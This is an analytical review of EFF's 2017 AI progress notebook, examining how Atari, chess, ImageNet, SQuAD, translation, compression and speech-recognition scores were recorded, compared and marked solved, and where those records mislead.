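The notebook is reliable enough to show roughly how well the best published systems did on a test by a given date, such as the end of 2015. Most of the mistakes above either affect rows that were never the best on their metric or shift a date by a few weeks or months. That was adequate for a policy group that wanted to know which fields were progressing quickly. Anyone quoting a particular score should check it in the linked paper first, especially if it is a record.

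The data are much less suitable for statistics about research as a whole. Because contributors prioritized the best results, the average row reports a better result than the average system achieved. The number of rows in a year also depends heavily on who was compiling them. CIFAR-10 has 23 results from 2015 and only five from 2016. Entries for CIFAR-100, MNIST and STL-10 also thin out or stop after the first week of January 2016. Researchers are very unlikely to have lost interest in all four datasets in the same week, so Benenson's list had probably ended. From then on, the graphs depended on what EFF and its volunteers added.

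## What did the notebook record about Atari games and chess?

Games take up more of the notebook than any other subject. Atari games supply about two thirds of the measurements in the September 2017 build. The chess ratings go back to 1984. Games produce their own scores, so researchers don't have to build a dataset or mark answers. But these scores are hard to compare, even within a single game.

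### The ladder of games

Eckersley and Nasser based their "ladder of games" on the argument that games are open-ended enough, in principle, to capture all of intelligence. They thought some existing or future game might be "AI complete", meaning that only a program with general intelligence could master it. They saw the learning programs of 2017 as climbing the first few rungs, among the simple arcade and strategy games.

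Abstract strategy games such as chess, Go and checkers were the easier case, because a program can play them without knowing anything about people or physics. Eckersley and Nasser considered this area largely solved at a superhuman level. The main remaining problem was getting programs to learn the rules for themselves.

The ladder was a helpful illustration, but it did not measure progress, because Eckersley and Nasser did not rank the games or explain how to tell when a program had climbed a rung. Nearly all their results came from near the bottom of the ladder.

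### What an Atari score measures

The Atari programs use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours the ones that earn more reward, in this case points. Researchers normally train an algorithm from scratch on each game, so an algorithm that does well on forty games has produced forty separate programs, each of which can play one game.

Eckersley and Nasser recorded raw scores, meaning the points that the game itself awards. The ranges vary enormously. Pong scores run from -21 to 21, every score on Skiing is negative, and the best score on Video Pinball is 949,604. Researchers often convert raw scores into percentages so that they can average across games:

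normalised score = 100% × (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Atari scores can be normalized so that random play gets 0% and the human player gets 100%. This works well when people are much better than random play, but not when they are only slightly better. For Double Dunk, a basketball game, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists scores of -16 for random play and -14.4 for the human. Because the gap is only 1.6 points, DQN's score of -21.6 becomes -350%, and the -0.3 scored by a tuned version of the newer Double DQN method becomes 981.25%. An average that includes such numbers can depend heavily on one strange game. The notebook avoided this problem by keeping a separate graph of raw scores for each game, but this gave readers 58 graphs to look at.

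### Three scores for one algorithm

If an Atari game always began the same way and contained no other randomness, a program could do well by memorising a sequence of moves. Researchers therefore vary the start. In tests labelled "noop", the game begins with a random number of idle moves, up to 30. In tests labelled "hs", for human start, the program takes over from a position sampled from 100 games played by experts. Human starts are harder on most games, probably because they put the program in positions it would not have reached by itself.

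Alien is a good example of how much this matters. The table gives the notebook's scores for algorithms listed under both conditions, and DQN's original score, which has no label.

| Algorithm | No label | Idle moves ("noop") | Human start ("hs") |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3,069 | 1,620 | 634 |
| Double DQN (tuned) | | 3,747.7 | 1,033.4 |
| Duelling networks | | 4,461.4 | 1,486.5 |
| Prioritised replay | | 4,203.8 | 1,334.7 |
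| Prior+Duel | | 3,941 | 823.7 |

Each algorithm's score was 2.5 to 5 times as high with idle moves as with a human start. These differences are larger than most of those between algorithms, so a graph that mixes the two conditions can easily mislead.

For example, the notebook has 16 scores on Alien from February 2015 to April 2016. A straight line fitted through all of them falls by about 40 points a month, which wrongly suggests that programs were getting worse at the game. A line through only the six scores labelled "noop" rises. The human-start scores fall, largely because A3C, which the notebook lists only with human starts, did badly on Alien in April 2016. Tracking only the best score so far avoids the false decline, but those best scores come almost entirely from noop starts, the easier condition.

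The type of start does not explain every difference, though. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives DQN normalised scores on Alien of 42.74% with idle moves and 7.07% with human starts. Using the random and human scores in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) (227.8 and 7,127.7), a raw score of 3,069 normalises to about 41% and 1,620 to about 20%. The unlabelled 3,069 was therefore very probably an idle-move score too, so the fall to 1,620 must have another cause, perhaps a new training run or another change in the test.

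The notebook may also credit the 634 to the wrong paper. It cites *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, but the human-start table in that paper has 570.2 for DQN on Alien. The 1,620 appears in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from two months later, so EFF may have taken both numbers from there.

Missing labels made other algorithms' scores misleading as well. Gorila, a version of DQN that trains on many machines at once, has a score of 813.5 on Alien in July 2015. On the graph this looks like a steep drop from DQN's 3,069 five months earlier. But *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists the 813.5 among human-start scores, where DQN had 570.2. Gorila's normalised score on Alien was 55% higher than DQN's with human starts, but 16% lower when games began with idle moves.

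### Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of bricks. The notebook's best score was 6.1 in July 2012. DQN raised it to 225 in December 2013 and 401.2 in February 2015. Double DQN reached 418.5 that November, and a version of A3C reached 766.8 in April 2016. C51, a method from July 2017, came close with 748. C51's test games began with idle moves, while A3C's began from positions in human play, so it isn't clear which method was better.

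The research papers report human scores of only about 30 on Breakout. DQN scored seven times as high in 2013, and the rest of the graph shows how far programs can exceed human scores. That might interest a researcher comparing methods, but it would hardly matter to a policy group that wanted to know whether programs could play the game.

The 225 also has the label "best", which seems to mean it came from the best run, not an average. The same label makes DQN appear to get worse at Enduro, a driving game, where its score falls from 661 in 2013 to 301.8 in 2015.

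In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms full of traps and must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points, so a program that learns from points has almost nothing to learn from at the start. All eight of the notebook's scores labelled "noop" are zero. The eight human-start scores are between 22 and 67, presumably because an expert had already brought the program closer to a reward.

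From July 2012 to August 2016, the best score on the game was 259, set by SARSA, whose entries on several other games are suspect. Then DDQN-PC reached 3,459, more than 13 times as much, and DQN-PixelCNN raised the record to 3,705.5 in March 2017. Both systems come from papers about exploration, in which researchers give a program a bonus for reaching situations it has rarely seen. The bonus encourages the program to keep moving through the rooms before it finds any points.

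Other methods didn't match this success. C51 set the notebook's best score on 14 Atari games in July 2017, but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. DQN-CTS, a close relative of DQN-PixelCNN, also scored zero in the paper that introduced DQN-PixelCNN. No single program held the records for all the games, though someone who looked only at the record for each game could imagine that one did.

### The games that remained unsolved

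Eckersley and Nasser wrote that programs could play most of the Atari games better than people, but not all. They marked 46 of the 58 Atari metrics as solved, which was also about three quarters of the solved metrics in the whole notebook. The other twelve entries cover eleven games, because Pitfall has two:

- Alien
- Asteroids
- Battle Zone
- Bowling
- Gravitar
- Montezuma's Revenge
- Ms. Pacman
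- Pitfall
- Private Eye
- Skiing
- Solaris

Programs had come much closer to the human score on some of the unsolved games than on others. The best score on Battle Zone was 37,150, about 0.1% below the human score of 37,187.5 in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. On Asteroids, the best program scored 5,093.1 against the human's 47,388.7, so solving it needed a far better program. The notebook labeled both games "not solved", though a slightly luckier test would have been enough for Battle Zone.

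A system described in *Rainbow*, a paper from October 2017, soon beat the human score on Alien. It combined several earlier improvements to DQN and scored 9,491.7 with idle moves, against a human score of 7,127.7. The paper also reports a new test of the method behind C51, which scored 4,055.8 on Alien, compared with 3,166 in the notebook. This 28% difference between two tests of one method suggests that small gaps between rival algorithms meant very little.

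### What the scores leave out

A raw score has a deeper limitation, which is that it hides what a result cost. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, argued that researchers who chase performance records will neglect other kinds of progress, such as learning from less data or using less computing power. They listed eight resources that a system may need: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human effort, computation, network facilities and time. In the simplest case, the value of a system to a user is:

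U = B(ψ) − Σ Cₓ(rₓ)

Here ψ is the system's performance, B(ψ) is the benefit the user gets from it, rₓ is the amount of resource x the system needs, and Cₓ is what that amount costs the user. The sum adds up the costs of all the resources. A large company might pay ten times as much for computing to get a modest improvement that would be worthless to a student with one computer.

Users have different needs, so there may be no single best system. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore recommended looking at the Pareto front, which is the set of systems that no rival beats on one dimension without being worse on another. An advance would be anything that extends the front, including a way to reach an old score with fewer resources.

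Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tried this on Atari, using the systems in EFF's notebook plus two newcomers, Rainbow and Reactor. The front consisted of versions of Reactor, a method called ES, and "Best linear" from 2012. ES and Best linear would not stand out on most of the notebook's graphs. On Breakout, for example, Best linear scored only 5.2 points and ES scored 9.5. But Best linear needed very little computation, and the ES system had trained for just one hour. The team concluded that researchers had paid little attention to computing costs at first and had become more concerned with efficiency later.

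The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the chart suggests. Many papers did not state how much computation they used, so Martínez-Plumed and colleagues estimated it roughly from the type of method, the training setup or later comparisons. None of the Atari papers in their table reported the hardware cost, and only two fully reported the software. These gaps also limit how much one can blame EFF for not tracking training efficiency. Eckersley and Nasser had admitted the omission, and they could not have copied most of these figures from the papers anyway.

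I think the criticism is right, and it matters for EFF's purpose. The best score at any price shows whether anybody can do something, but a civil liberties group also needs to know who can afford to do it. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues pointed out that a powerful capability that needs few resources may become available to malicious users. For a technology like face recognition, a fall in cost could well matter more than another percentage point of accuracy.

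### Atari since 2017

According to *Atari Games*, a page on the benchmark-results site Codesota, in 2020 a program called Agent57 became the first to beat the human score on all 57 games. Researchers have since put more emphasis on sample efficiency, meaning how little a program has to play before it becomes good. The amount of play needed is one of the requirements that raw scores leave out.

Our World in Data's *Performance of artificial intelligence systems on Atari games* plots average performance relative to people. It lists Rainbow, R2D2, MuZero and GDI-H3 as record holders, but not Agent57. The two accounts are compatible because a system can get a very high average from enormous scores on a few games while still failing at others.

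Researchers still use Atari games, but with different test rules. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) uses "sticky actions", so the emulator sometimes repeats the program's previous move instead of carrying out the new one. It reports the average score over the last three evaluations, whereas earlier researchers often picked the best version of the program from the whole of training. Double DQN scores 508.9 on Amidar under these rules, compared with 1,793.3 in the notebook. Adding the 2025 result to EFF's table without a label would create another false decline.

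### Chess and the Elo formula

Chess seems to avoid these problems, because programs play against each other and get a rating on a familiar scale. The Elo system calculates ratings from the results of games. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the expected score for A is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Two players with equal ratings each expect to score 50%, and a player rated 200 points higher than the opponent expects about 76%. Our World in Data's *Chess ability of the best computers* lists a novice at 800, an intermediate player at 1,700, an expert at 2,300 and the highest-rated human ever at 2,882.

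The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 100 points to every player on a list would not change any predictions. A rating therefore has meaning only within a group of players connected by games, and the same number on two separate lists may represent different strengths. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a related point, that Elo can express the chance of beating somebody but does not measure ability in any wider sense. A rise of 100 points represents the same betting odds at the bottom of the scale as at the top, but not necessarily the same amount of chess knowledge.

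The notebook's series begins at the end of 1984 with the Novag Super Constellation, rated 1,631, and ends in February 2017 with the program Stockfish, rated 3,393. By the formula, the 1984 machine would score about one point in 25,000 games against Stockfish. Nobody could realistically check this by playing them against each other, so the comparison depends on a long chain of programs in between. It also depends on combining different rating lists, since the first rating, like most of the series, comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association and the last comes from CCRL.

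### Where the chess lists do not fit together

The clearest problem is in 2006, when CCRL's list rated the program Rybka 1.1 at 2,995 in May and the Swedish list rated its successor, Rybka 1.2, at 2,902 in December. If the two ratings were comparable, the older version would be 93 points stronger, and its expected score against the newer one would be 63%. It is much more likely that the lists used different opponents and computers.

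This makes progress appear to stop for two and a half years on a graph of the best rating so far, because no later entry passes 2,995 until the end of 2008. But the top rating on the Swedish list alone rose from 2,808 at the end of 2005 to 2,902 at the end of 2006 and 2,935 at the end of 2007.

The Swedish ratings also have a break in 2008, when the top rating rose by 303 points, from 2,935 to 3,238, by far the largest annual increase in the series. By the formula, the new leader would score 85% against the old one. But the program had changed from Rybka 2.3.1 to Deep Rybka 3, and the listed computer from a 1.2 GHz Athlon with 256 MB of memory to a 2.4 GHz Q6600 with 2 GB. The Q6600 also has four cores, and "Deep" versions of Rybka could use several at once.

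The chess table at least makes this visible, since its entries usually name the computer as well as the program. Few of the Atari entries contain anything similar. One can therefore group the Swedish ratings by machine:

| Listed computer | First year-end rating | Last year-end rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| K6-2, 450 MHz | 2,594 (1999) | 2,607 (2000) | 13 |
| Athlon, 1.2 GHz | 2,709 (2001) | 2,935 (2007) | 226 |
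| Q6600, 2.4 GHz | 3,238 (2008) | 3,366 (2016) | 128 |

From the end of 1998 to the end of 2016, the top Swedish rating rose by 906 points. About 59% of that rise, or 539 points, came in the three years when the listed computer changed. Programmers also improved the software in those years, so the smooth-looking rise on the graph combines hardware and software progress, and the ratings alone cannot separate them.

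On the Q6600, the top rating hardly changed over five years, from 3,238 in 2008 to 3,241 in 2013. It fell by six points in 2009, although the leader was still Deep Rybka 3 on the same computer, because a rating also depends on a program's opponents and on how the organisers calculate the list. Differences of a few points from one year to the next are therefore not worth interpreting.

Deep Blue fits the series least well. The notebook gives it a rating of 2,725, plus or minus 25, for May 1997, based on an answer on Quora. The best Swedish rating was 2,337 at the end of 1996 and 2,418 at the end of 1997, so Deep Blue appears as a spike between them. On the graph, ordinary computers do not overtake it until the end of 2002.

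That might be roughly correct, since Deep Blue was a special-purpose supercomputer and the others were machines that people could buy. But Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match of only six games, far too few to determine a rating to within 25 points.

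## What did it record about vision and reading comprehension?

The vision and reading tests in the notebook are simpler than chess ratings, which depend on which other programs are on the list. Every system answers the same questions, and the right answers are fixed. Readers can therefore compare two scores on the same test fairly directly, but it is much harder to know what either score means outside the test.

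### ImageNet

ImageNet is a public collection of more than 14 million pictures. Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators created it in 2009 because researchers were short of training data, according to AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), part of Stanford University's annual survey of the field. The annual contest used about 1.2 million training pictures from the collection, in 1,000 categories. Some categories are very similar, including more than a hundred breeds of dog.

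For each test picture, a program lists five guesses. It makes an error if none of the five matches the picture's label:

error = pictures whose label is missing from the five guesses / all test pictures

Programs get five guesses because a photograph often shows several things but has only one label. If a photograph of a teapot on a table is labeled "teapot", a program that guesses "table" first has not really made a mistake.

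Eckersley and Nasser give these errors for the eight years of the contest. The last column is the percentage by which the error fell from the previous year.

| Year | System or team | Error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC UIUC | 28.19% | |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.77% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.42% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.74% | 28% |
| 2014 | VGG | 7.41% | 37% |
| 2015 | MSRA | 3.57% | 52% |
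| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 16% |
| 2017 | WMW | 2.25% | 25% |

The 2014 row is wrong if the table is meant to show winners. Google's GoogLeNet won the classification contest that year with an error of about 6.7%, and VGG came second.

AlexNet was a neural network with many layers that three researchers at the University of Toronto trained on graphics cards. The leading systems of 2010 and 2011 had relied on visual features designed by hand, whereas AlexNet learned its own from the pictures. It cut the error by more than nine percentage points in a year, and most of the other contestants soon switched to networks of the same kind. The 16.42% error rate is for the version that learned only from the contest's own training pictures. A version that also used other ImageNet pictures got 15.3%.

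The largest proportional improvement came in 2015, when a Microsoft team's 152-layer network made about half as many mistakes as the previous year's leaders. On a graph of the error, 2012 looks like the biggest advance and the later years look like a slowdown, because halving an already low error rate appears as only a small drop.

The human error rate usually given for ImageNet is 5.1%, which would mean that programs overtook people in 2015. An article that Strategic Study India (2017) reposted includes an illustration credited to EFF, with a caption that gives the year as 2016. The human figure comes mostly from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who practised and then labelled 1,500 pictures. A second person, who labelled 258, got 12% of them wrong. Many of Karpathy's mistakes were on fine distinctions such as dog breeds, so "better than humans" partly meant better than a non-expert at making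 those distinctions.

After the ImageNet contest ended in 2017, researchers kept using the dataset but allowed one guess per image instead of five. By 2021 the best systems got about 90% right under this rule. The five-guess score does not usefully separate current systems. AI Index (2021) has a section called "Harder Tests Beyond ImageNet".

### CIFAR-10 and the flat line

Scores on CIFAR-10 were near the maximum before the notebook existed. The best score rose from 80.0% in July 2011 to 90.5% at the end of 2012 and 96.53% in February 2015, then stopped rising. Karpathy had estimated his own accuracy at about 94%. The best entry from 2017 was 0.18 percentage points below the record, a difference of 18 pictures out of the 10,000 in the test.

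The curve for CIFAR-100 is also nearly flat, but at a much lower level. The best score in the notebook was 75.7% in September 2014 and 77.29% in May 2016, and no result from the following year beat it. A reader could conclude that progress on the harder test had stalled.

By the middle of 2017, a network called DenseNet had reached about 83% accuracy on CIFAR-100, and another method had passed 97% on CIFAR-10, but the September 2017 build includes neither result. A flat line on one of the project's graphs can mean that systems are near the maximum score, that research has stalled, or that nobody at EFF had entered the latest papers.

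By 2020 the best systems got about 99.5% on CIFAR-10, and it no longer separates the leading ones.

### bAbI's toy stories

Facebook's researchers generated the bAbI stories with a program that simulates characters who move between rooms and pick things up. In a typical story, Anna might take the ball to the kitchen, put it down, and go into the garden. The question is where the ball is. Other questions involve counting, simple deduction or directions. The vocabulary is tiny and the sentences follow fixed patterns.

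The questions are so easy for people that the interesting measurement is how many training examples a program needs. QRN scored 99.7% with 10,000 examples of each kind of question and 90.1% with 1,000, so its wrong answers rose from 3 per thousand to 99. EntNet, a competing program from the same month, dropped from 99.5% to 89.1%. A program has to generalise when it has too few examples to learn nearly every pattern that the story generator uses.

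DMN's suspiciously high score of 93.6% in the 1,000-example table came from extra labels. *Ask Me Anything*, the paper that introduced DMN, describes training it with the same kind of extra labels as the 93.3% system in the other table. Those two scores can be compared with each other, but not with any other score in either table.

The record for 1,000 examples does not change after June 2015 if DMN is included. Without DMN, the best score rises from 86.1% in March 2015 to 90.1% in December 2016 and 91.3% in March 2017, when a system called GA+MAGE set the last record in the table.

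Researchers moved on to larger collections of real text soon afterwards, and bAbI does not separate current language models.

### SQuAD and its two scores

For the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, Stanford's researchers paid people to write more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer is a run of words from the paragraph. One paragraph about rain describes droplets that merge when they collide with other drops or with ice crystals within a cloud. The question is where the droplets collide with ice crystals, and the correct answer is "within a cloud".

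Exact match, the stricter score, is the percentage of questions on which the program's answer is the same as one of the reference answers, ignoring capitals, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". The other score, F1, gives credit for overlap. Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020), in *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, define F1 as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with equal weight on each. For a SQuAD answer:

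- precision (P) = shared words / words in the program's answer
- recall (R) = shared words / words in the reference answer
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a program answers "ice crystals within a cloud". Without the "a", its answer has four words and the reference answer has two, "within" and "cloud", both of which the program found. Precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/2, so:

F1 = (2 × 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

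The program gets 67% on F1 for this question and 0% on exact match. If a question has several reference answers, the program is scored against the closest one. The overall score is the average over all questions.

F1 gives partial credit to an answer that starts a word too early, which is reasonable, but it also gives partial credit to some wrong answers. If the reference is "July 1916" and the program picks "July 1918" from elsewhere in the paragraph, it gets 50%. Eckersley and Nasser observed that F1 and exact match are closely correlated, which is generally true, but the two scores can rank programs differently. In the summer of 2017, MEMEN beat ReasoNet on exact match, 75.4 to 73.4, and narrowly lost to it on F1, 82.7 to 82.9.

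The table gives the best scores at the two ends of the notebook's record, with the human scores from Stanford's public leaderboard.

| | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2016 | 71.6 | 80.4 |
| 20 September 2017 | 78.8 | 85.9 |
| Human score | 82.3 | 91.2 |

In less than a year, programs closed about two thirds of the gap with human scores on exact match and half of the gap on F1. The human scores are below 100 mostly because people disagree about where an answer begins and ends. They also depend on how they are calculated. Stanford's original 2016 paper reported human scores of 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1, and programs had already passed that exact match score in August 2017.

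Both record scores came from ensembles, which combine the answers of several copies of a network. The system that led in November 2016 scored 71.6 on exact match as an ensemble and 66.2 as a single network. The single-network score was the better guide to what an inexpensive product could do.

The competition moved quickly enough to cause problems for the people recording it. In a build made a few weeks before the September one, Eckersley and Nasser listed a system called DCN+ with the same two scores as a rival, RMR. The September build has the corrected DCN+ scores, 78.7 and 85.6.

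In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba passed the human score for exact match on the SQuAD leaderboard. By that October, Google's BERT had passed the human scores on both of the leaderboard's measures. This version of SQuAD no longer distinguishes between current systems.

### Translation, code and school exams

For translation, Eckersley and Nasser used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that compares a program's translation with a professional one. It is based on the share of the program's single words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, that also appear in the professional version:

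BLEU = 100 × b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ to p₄ are those four shares, and b is a penalty for translations that are too short. From February 2014 to May 2017, the best score rose from 37 to 41.29 for English to French and from 20.7 to 26.36 for English to German. English to Romanian rose from 28.9 to 29.88 in ten months. BLEU depends on the language and the texts, so the gap between the French and German scores doesn't measure how much better the French translations were. Eckersley and Nasser acknowledged that human judgement is the real test and that Google used it for its own system, but human judgement is expensive and hard to repeat. BLEU scores kept rising after 2017, but by 2022 researchers who compare translation measures were advising people to stop using BLEU, which is poor at distinguishing between current systems.

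Code generation was much further from being solved than ImageNet. Eckersley and Nasser called it "presently a very unsolved problem". Card2Code's accuracy is the percentage of game cards for which a system writes exactly the same code as the human programmer, and Data Skeptic described it as quite low. The September build has no table of scores, but the published record for Hearthstone cards was 6.1% in 2016 and 22.7% by April 2017. The system that reached 22.7% also had a BLEU score of 79.2, so most of its programs closely resembled the right one without matching it. Exact match is too strict for code because it rejects programs that do the same job in a different way. BLEU is too lenient because it can give a high score to a program that fails because of one wrong symbol. Later researchers preferred tests that run the code and check the result, and Card2Code does not distinguish between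 current systems.

The Allen Institute had collected 5,059 real science exam questions. On questions without diagrams, its Aristo system got 61.3% at the elementary level and 57.9% at the middle school level. On questions with diagrams, it got 36.3% and 34.3%. Most such questions offer four choices, so guessing would get about 25%, and Aristo was not far above that on the questions with diagrams. In 2019, the Allen Institute's staff reported that a newer Aristo had scored above 90% on the questions without diagrams from a New York exam for 13- and 14-year-olds. The 2017 questions are now too easy to separate the best systems.

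### What a policy reader could learn from the curves

EFF wanted to know which types of AI it should start to engage with, and for that purpose the curves were fairly good at showing on which tests programs would soon match human performance. The exact-match score on SQuAD, for example, rose by 7.2 points in ten and a half months. A straight line extended from there would have reached the human score around February 2018, and programs reached it in January. The curves also showed that programs were much better at sorting photographs than at reading diagrams or writing code, which would have surprised some people who had read only the headlines.

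The curves were worse at showing where the next advance would come from. *Attention Is All You Need*, a Google paper from June 2017, introduced the Transformer, the design on which BERT and nearly all later large language models are based. It reported a BLEU score of 28.4 for English to German translation, two points higher than anything in the notebook, but the translation tables in the September build end in May. Even if somebody had added the result, it would have looked like a good result in translation. A reader could not have told from BLEU scores that the same design would soon become dominant in reading comprehension, science questions and programming.

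None of the notebook's nine image classification metrics is about faces, which is odd for a group that worries about surveillance. ImageNet is a poor substitute because it can't show how often a program flags someone who isn't on the list, the mistake that matters most when the police search a crowd. In ImageNet, every picture has a correct label, and the program only has to choose it from 1,000 options. If a camera checks 100,000 people for ten suspects and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent, it produces about 2,000 false alarms. EFF would have learned more from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's tests of commercial face recognition, which were already under way and which AI Index later covered, than from more CIFAR-10 scores.

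### What a dataset score leaves out

Researchers usually publish a single number, which always leaves something out. Blagec and colleagues examined results from 3,867 papers in a public database and found that 77.2% of the datasets had only one type of measure. When researchers used BLEU, they reported it alone 80.2% of the time. The most common measure was accuracy, the percentage of correct answers, which is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. If 95% of the examples belong to one category, a program that always names that category is 95% accurate even though it can't tell the categories apart.

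This objection is much weaker for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, whose designers balanced the categories, than for the rare things a policy reader might care about, such as fraud, disease or suspects in a crowd.

A more serious problem is that a program can do well on a test without having the ability the test is named after. The notebook's MNIST table contains an example. One row lists an error of 0.78% on handwritten digits, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), which is mainly about how to fool image programs by making small, calculated changes to a picture. The 0.78% belongs to a network trained to resist such changes, and it still got about 18% of the altered digits wrong. A similar network without the extra training got about 89% wrong. EFF's table includes the score on ordinary digits but not the paper's more famous finding about altered ones.

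In July 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen published systems, several of them in the notebook, on SQuAD paragraphs with a misleading sentence added to the end. The added sentence did not change the correct answer and would rarely confuse a person, but the systems' average F1 score fell from 75% to 36%. The programs had apparently learned to look for a phrase near words that resembled the question, which works well on ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs. This is good evidence that SQuAD scores exaggerated how well programs could read. The progress was still real, because the systems that scored best on the original questions were better at answering those questions.

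Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, likewise complain, more generally, that models with supposedly superhuman scores on question answering often fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. They also argue that public test questions leak into training data, so a model can memorise the answers. Leakage is a major problem for models that learn from much of the web, but probably a small one for the notebook, since most systems in its reading tables learned mainly from each dataset's own training questions. A subtler form of overfitting was present in 2017, because hundreds of teams had been adjusting their methods to the same few test sets for years, and some of the gains may have been specific to those sets.

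The tests also have faults. Cohn, in a chapter for the OECD, points out that studies that follow scores over time do not show how the tests are changing or whether they measure enough. This matters for the notebook's CNN reading test, in which a program fills in a missing name in a summary of a news story. The best score rose from 63.8% in June 2015 to 78.6% in March 2017, and Eckersley and Nasser had not decided whether to count the test as solved. A paper in their own table, *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (2016), had checked a hundred of the questions by hand and found that about a quarter were ambiguous, very hard even for people, or spoiled by errors in how a program had prepared the text. The paper concluded that it would be hard for systems to score much above 75%, so most of the 21 points that seemed to remain were probably out of reach.

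## How did it treat metrics that were solved, replaced or abandoned?

At the bottom of the notebook, Eckersley and Nasser printed the whole taxonomy with "SOLVED", "not solved" or "?" beside each metric. The CNN test has a question mark because its status was undecided. The list has no separate mark for tests that researchers had abandoned or replaced, so those tests had to get one of the same three marks.

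### How a metric got its mark

The marks fit a rule based on a metric's target, which is the score that counts as success and is often a human score. A metric is "SOLVED" once a program reaches its target and "not solved" if none has. A question mark means that nobody had set a target.

The target is a strict cut-off, as the near miss on Battle Zone shows. The two versions of bAbI share a target. The best score with less training data, 93.6%, falls short of it, and the best score with more, 99.7%, meets it, so the target must be above the first score and no higher than the second.

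Three metrics have no scores but were entered as solved in the code. Two are for adjusting a prediction model so that it makes certain errors equally often for different groups of people, and the third is for federated learning. "SOLVED" here means only that researchers had published a method, which is no evidence that courts or lenders used it. The label was a poor choice for the fairness metrics because EFF considered unfair automated decisions the most urgent harm.

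The marks also don't distinguish nearly solved problems from exceptionally hard ones, although EFF had asked about both at the launch. For example, Battle Zone and Card2Code are both marked "Not solved".

### Text compression

The text compression metric shows how much "solved" depends on the target. A program that predicts text well can compress it into less space, because it needs to store less information about characters that it could have guessed. The score is the average number of bits per character:

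bits per character = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(xᵢ)

N is the number of characters, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the program gave to the character that came next. A score of 1 means the program is as uncertain as if it always had to choose between two equally likely characters. The notebook's record, 1.27 in March 2017, corresponds to about 2.4 equally likely characters.

Eckersley and Nasser marked this metric as solved and cited a human estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits from a 1951 paper by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon had people guess the next letter of a passage, counted how many guesses they needed, and used the counts to calculate 0.6 as a lower limit and 1.3 as an upper limit. A program with a score of 1.27 has passed only the upper limit. If the target had been 0.95, the middle of the range, the metric would have been far from solved.

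The margin of 0.03 is also too small to mean much, because the texts were different. Shannon counted only 26 letters and the space, while the notebook's metric uses raw Wikipedia text, with capitals, punctuation and formatting codes. Eckersley and Nasser acknowledged that later human estimates depend on the text and are sometimes much higher than 1.3.

EFF named the metric after the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress 100 million bytes of Wikipedia, but filled the table with results from research papers on neural networks. The contest's 2009 winner had already reduced the text to about 15.9 million bytes, or 1.28 bits per character, including the program needed to restore it. A conventional compression program had therefore beaten the upper estimate of human performance eight years before the notebook's neural networks did.

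### Switchboard

Microsoft announced in October 2016, in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, that its software transcribed the Switchboard calls as accurately as professional transcribers. IBM disputed this five months later in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. IBM remeasured human error rates and got lower figures on both Switchboard, where strangers discuss a set topic, and CallHome, where people talk to family and friends.

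| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Human error, measured by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Human error, measured by IBM | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's program, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft sent the recordings through its ordinary transcription process, while IBM took the best result from a small group of careful transcribers. Either can be a fair standard, depending on whether the software has to replace a typical transcriber or an excellent one.

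The notebook marks the Switchboard metric "SOLVED", with IBM's 5.5% error rate as the best score. The mark is correct by Microsoft's human baseline but not by IBM's, and the IBM paper that reported the score argued that programs had not yet reached human level. In August 2017 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.1%, equal to IBM's human figure, but the notebook's September build does not include that result.

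The notebook has a second metric for what it calls the full set of calls. Its table lists IBM's program at 10.3%, which is the score for CallHome alone, whereas Deep Speech's 16% covers CallHome and Switchboard together. The table therefore understates how much programs improved. The larger gap between IBM's program and IBM's transcribers did not affect the count of solved metrics, because this metric has a question mark.

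### What the tally measures

The September 2017 build counts 62 of its 134 metrics as solved, or 46%. But 46 of the 62 are single Atari games. Without the 58 Atari entries, the figure is 16 out of 76, or 21%. Counting the printed marks by subject gives:

| Subject | Solved | Not solved | ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 46 | 12 | 0 |
| Chess and Go | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Vision | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| Speech recognition | 5 | 0 | 5 |
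| Reading, translation and other language | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Science and technical problems | 0 | 7 | 3 |
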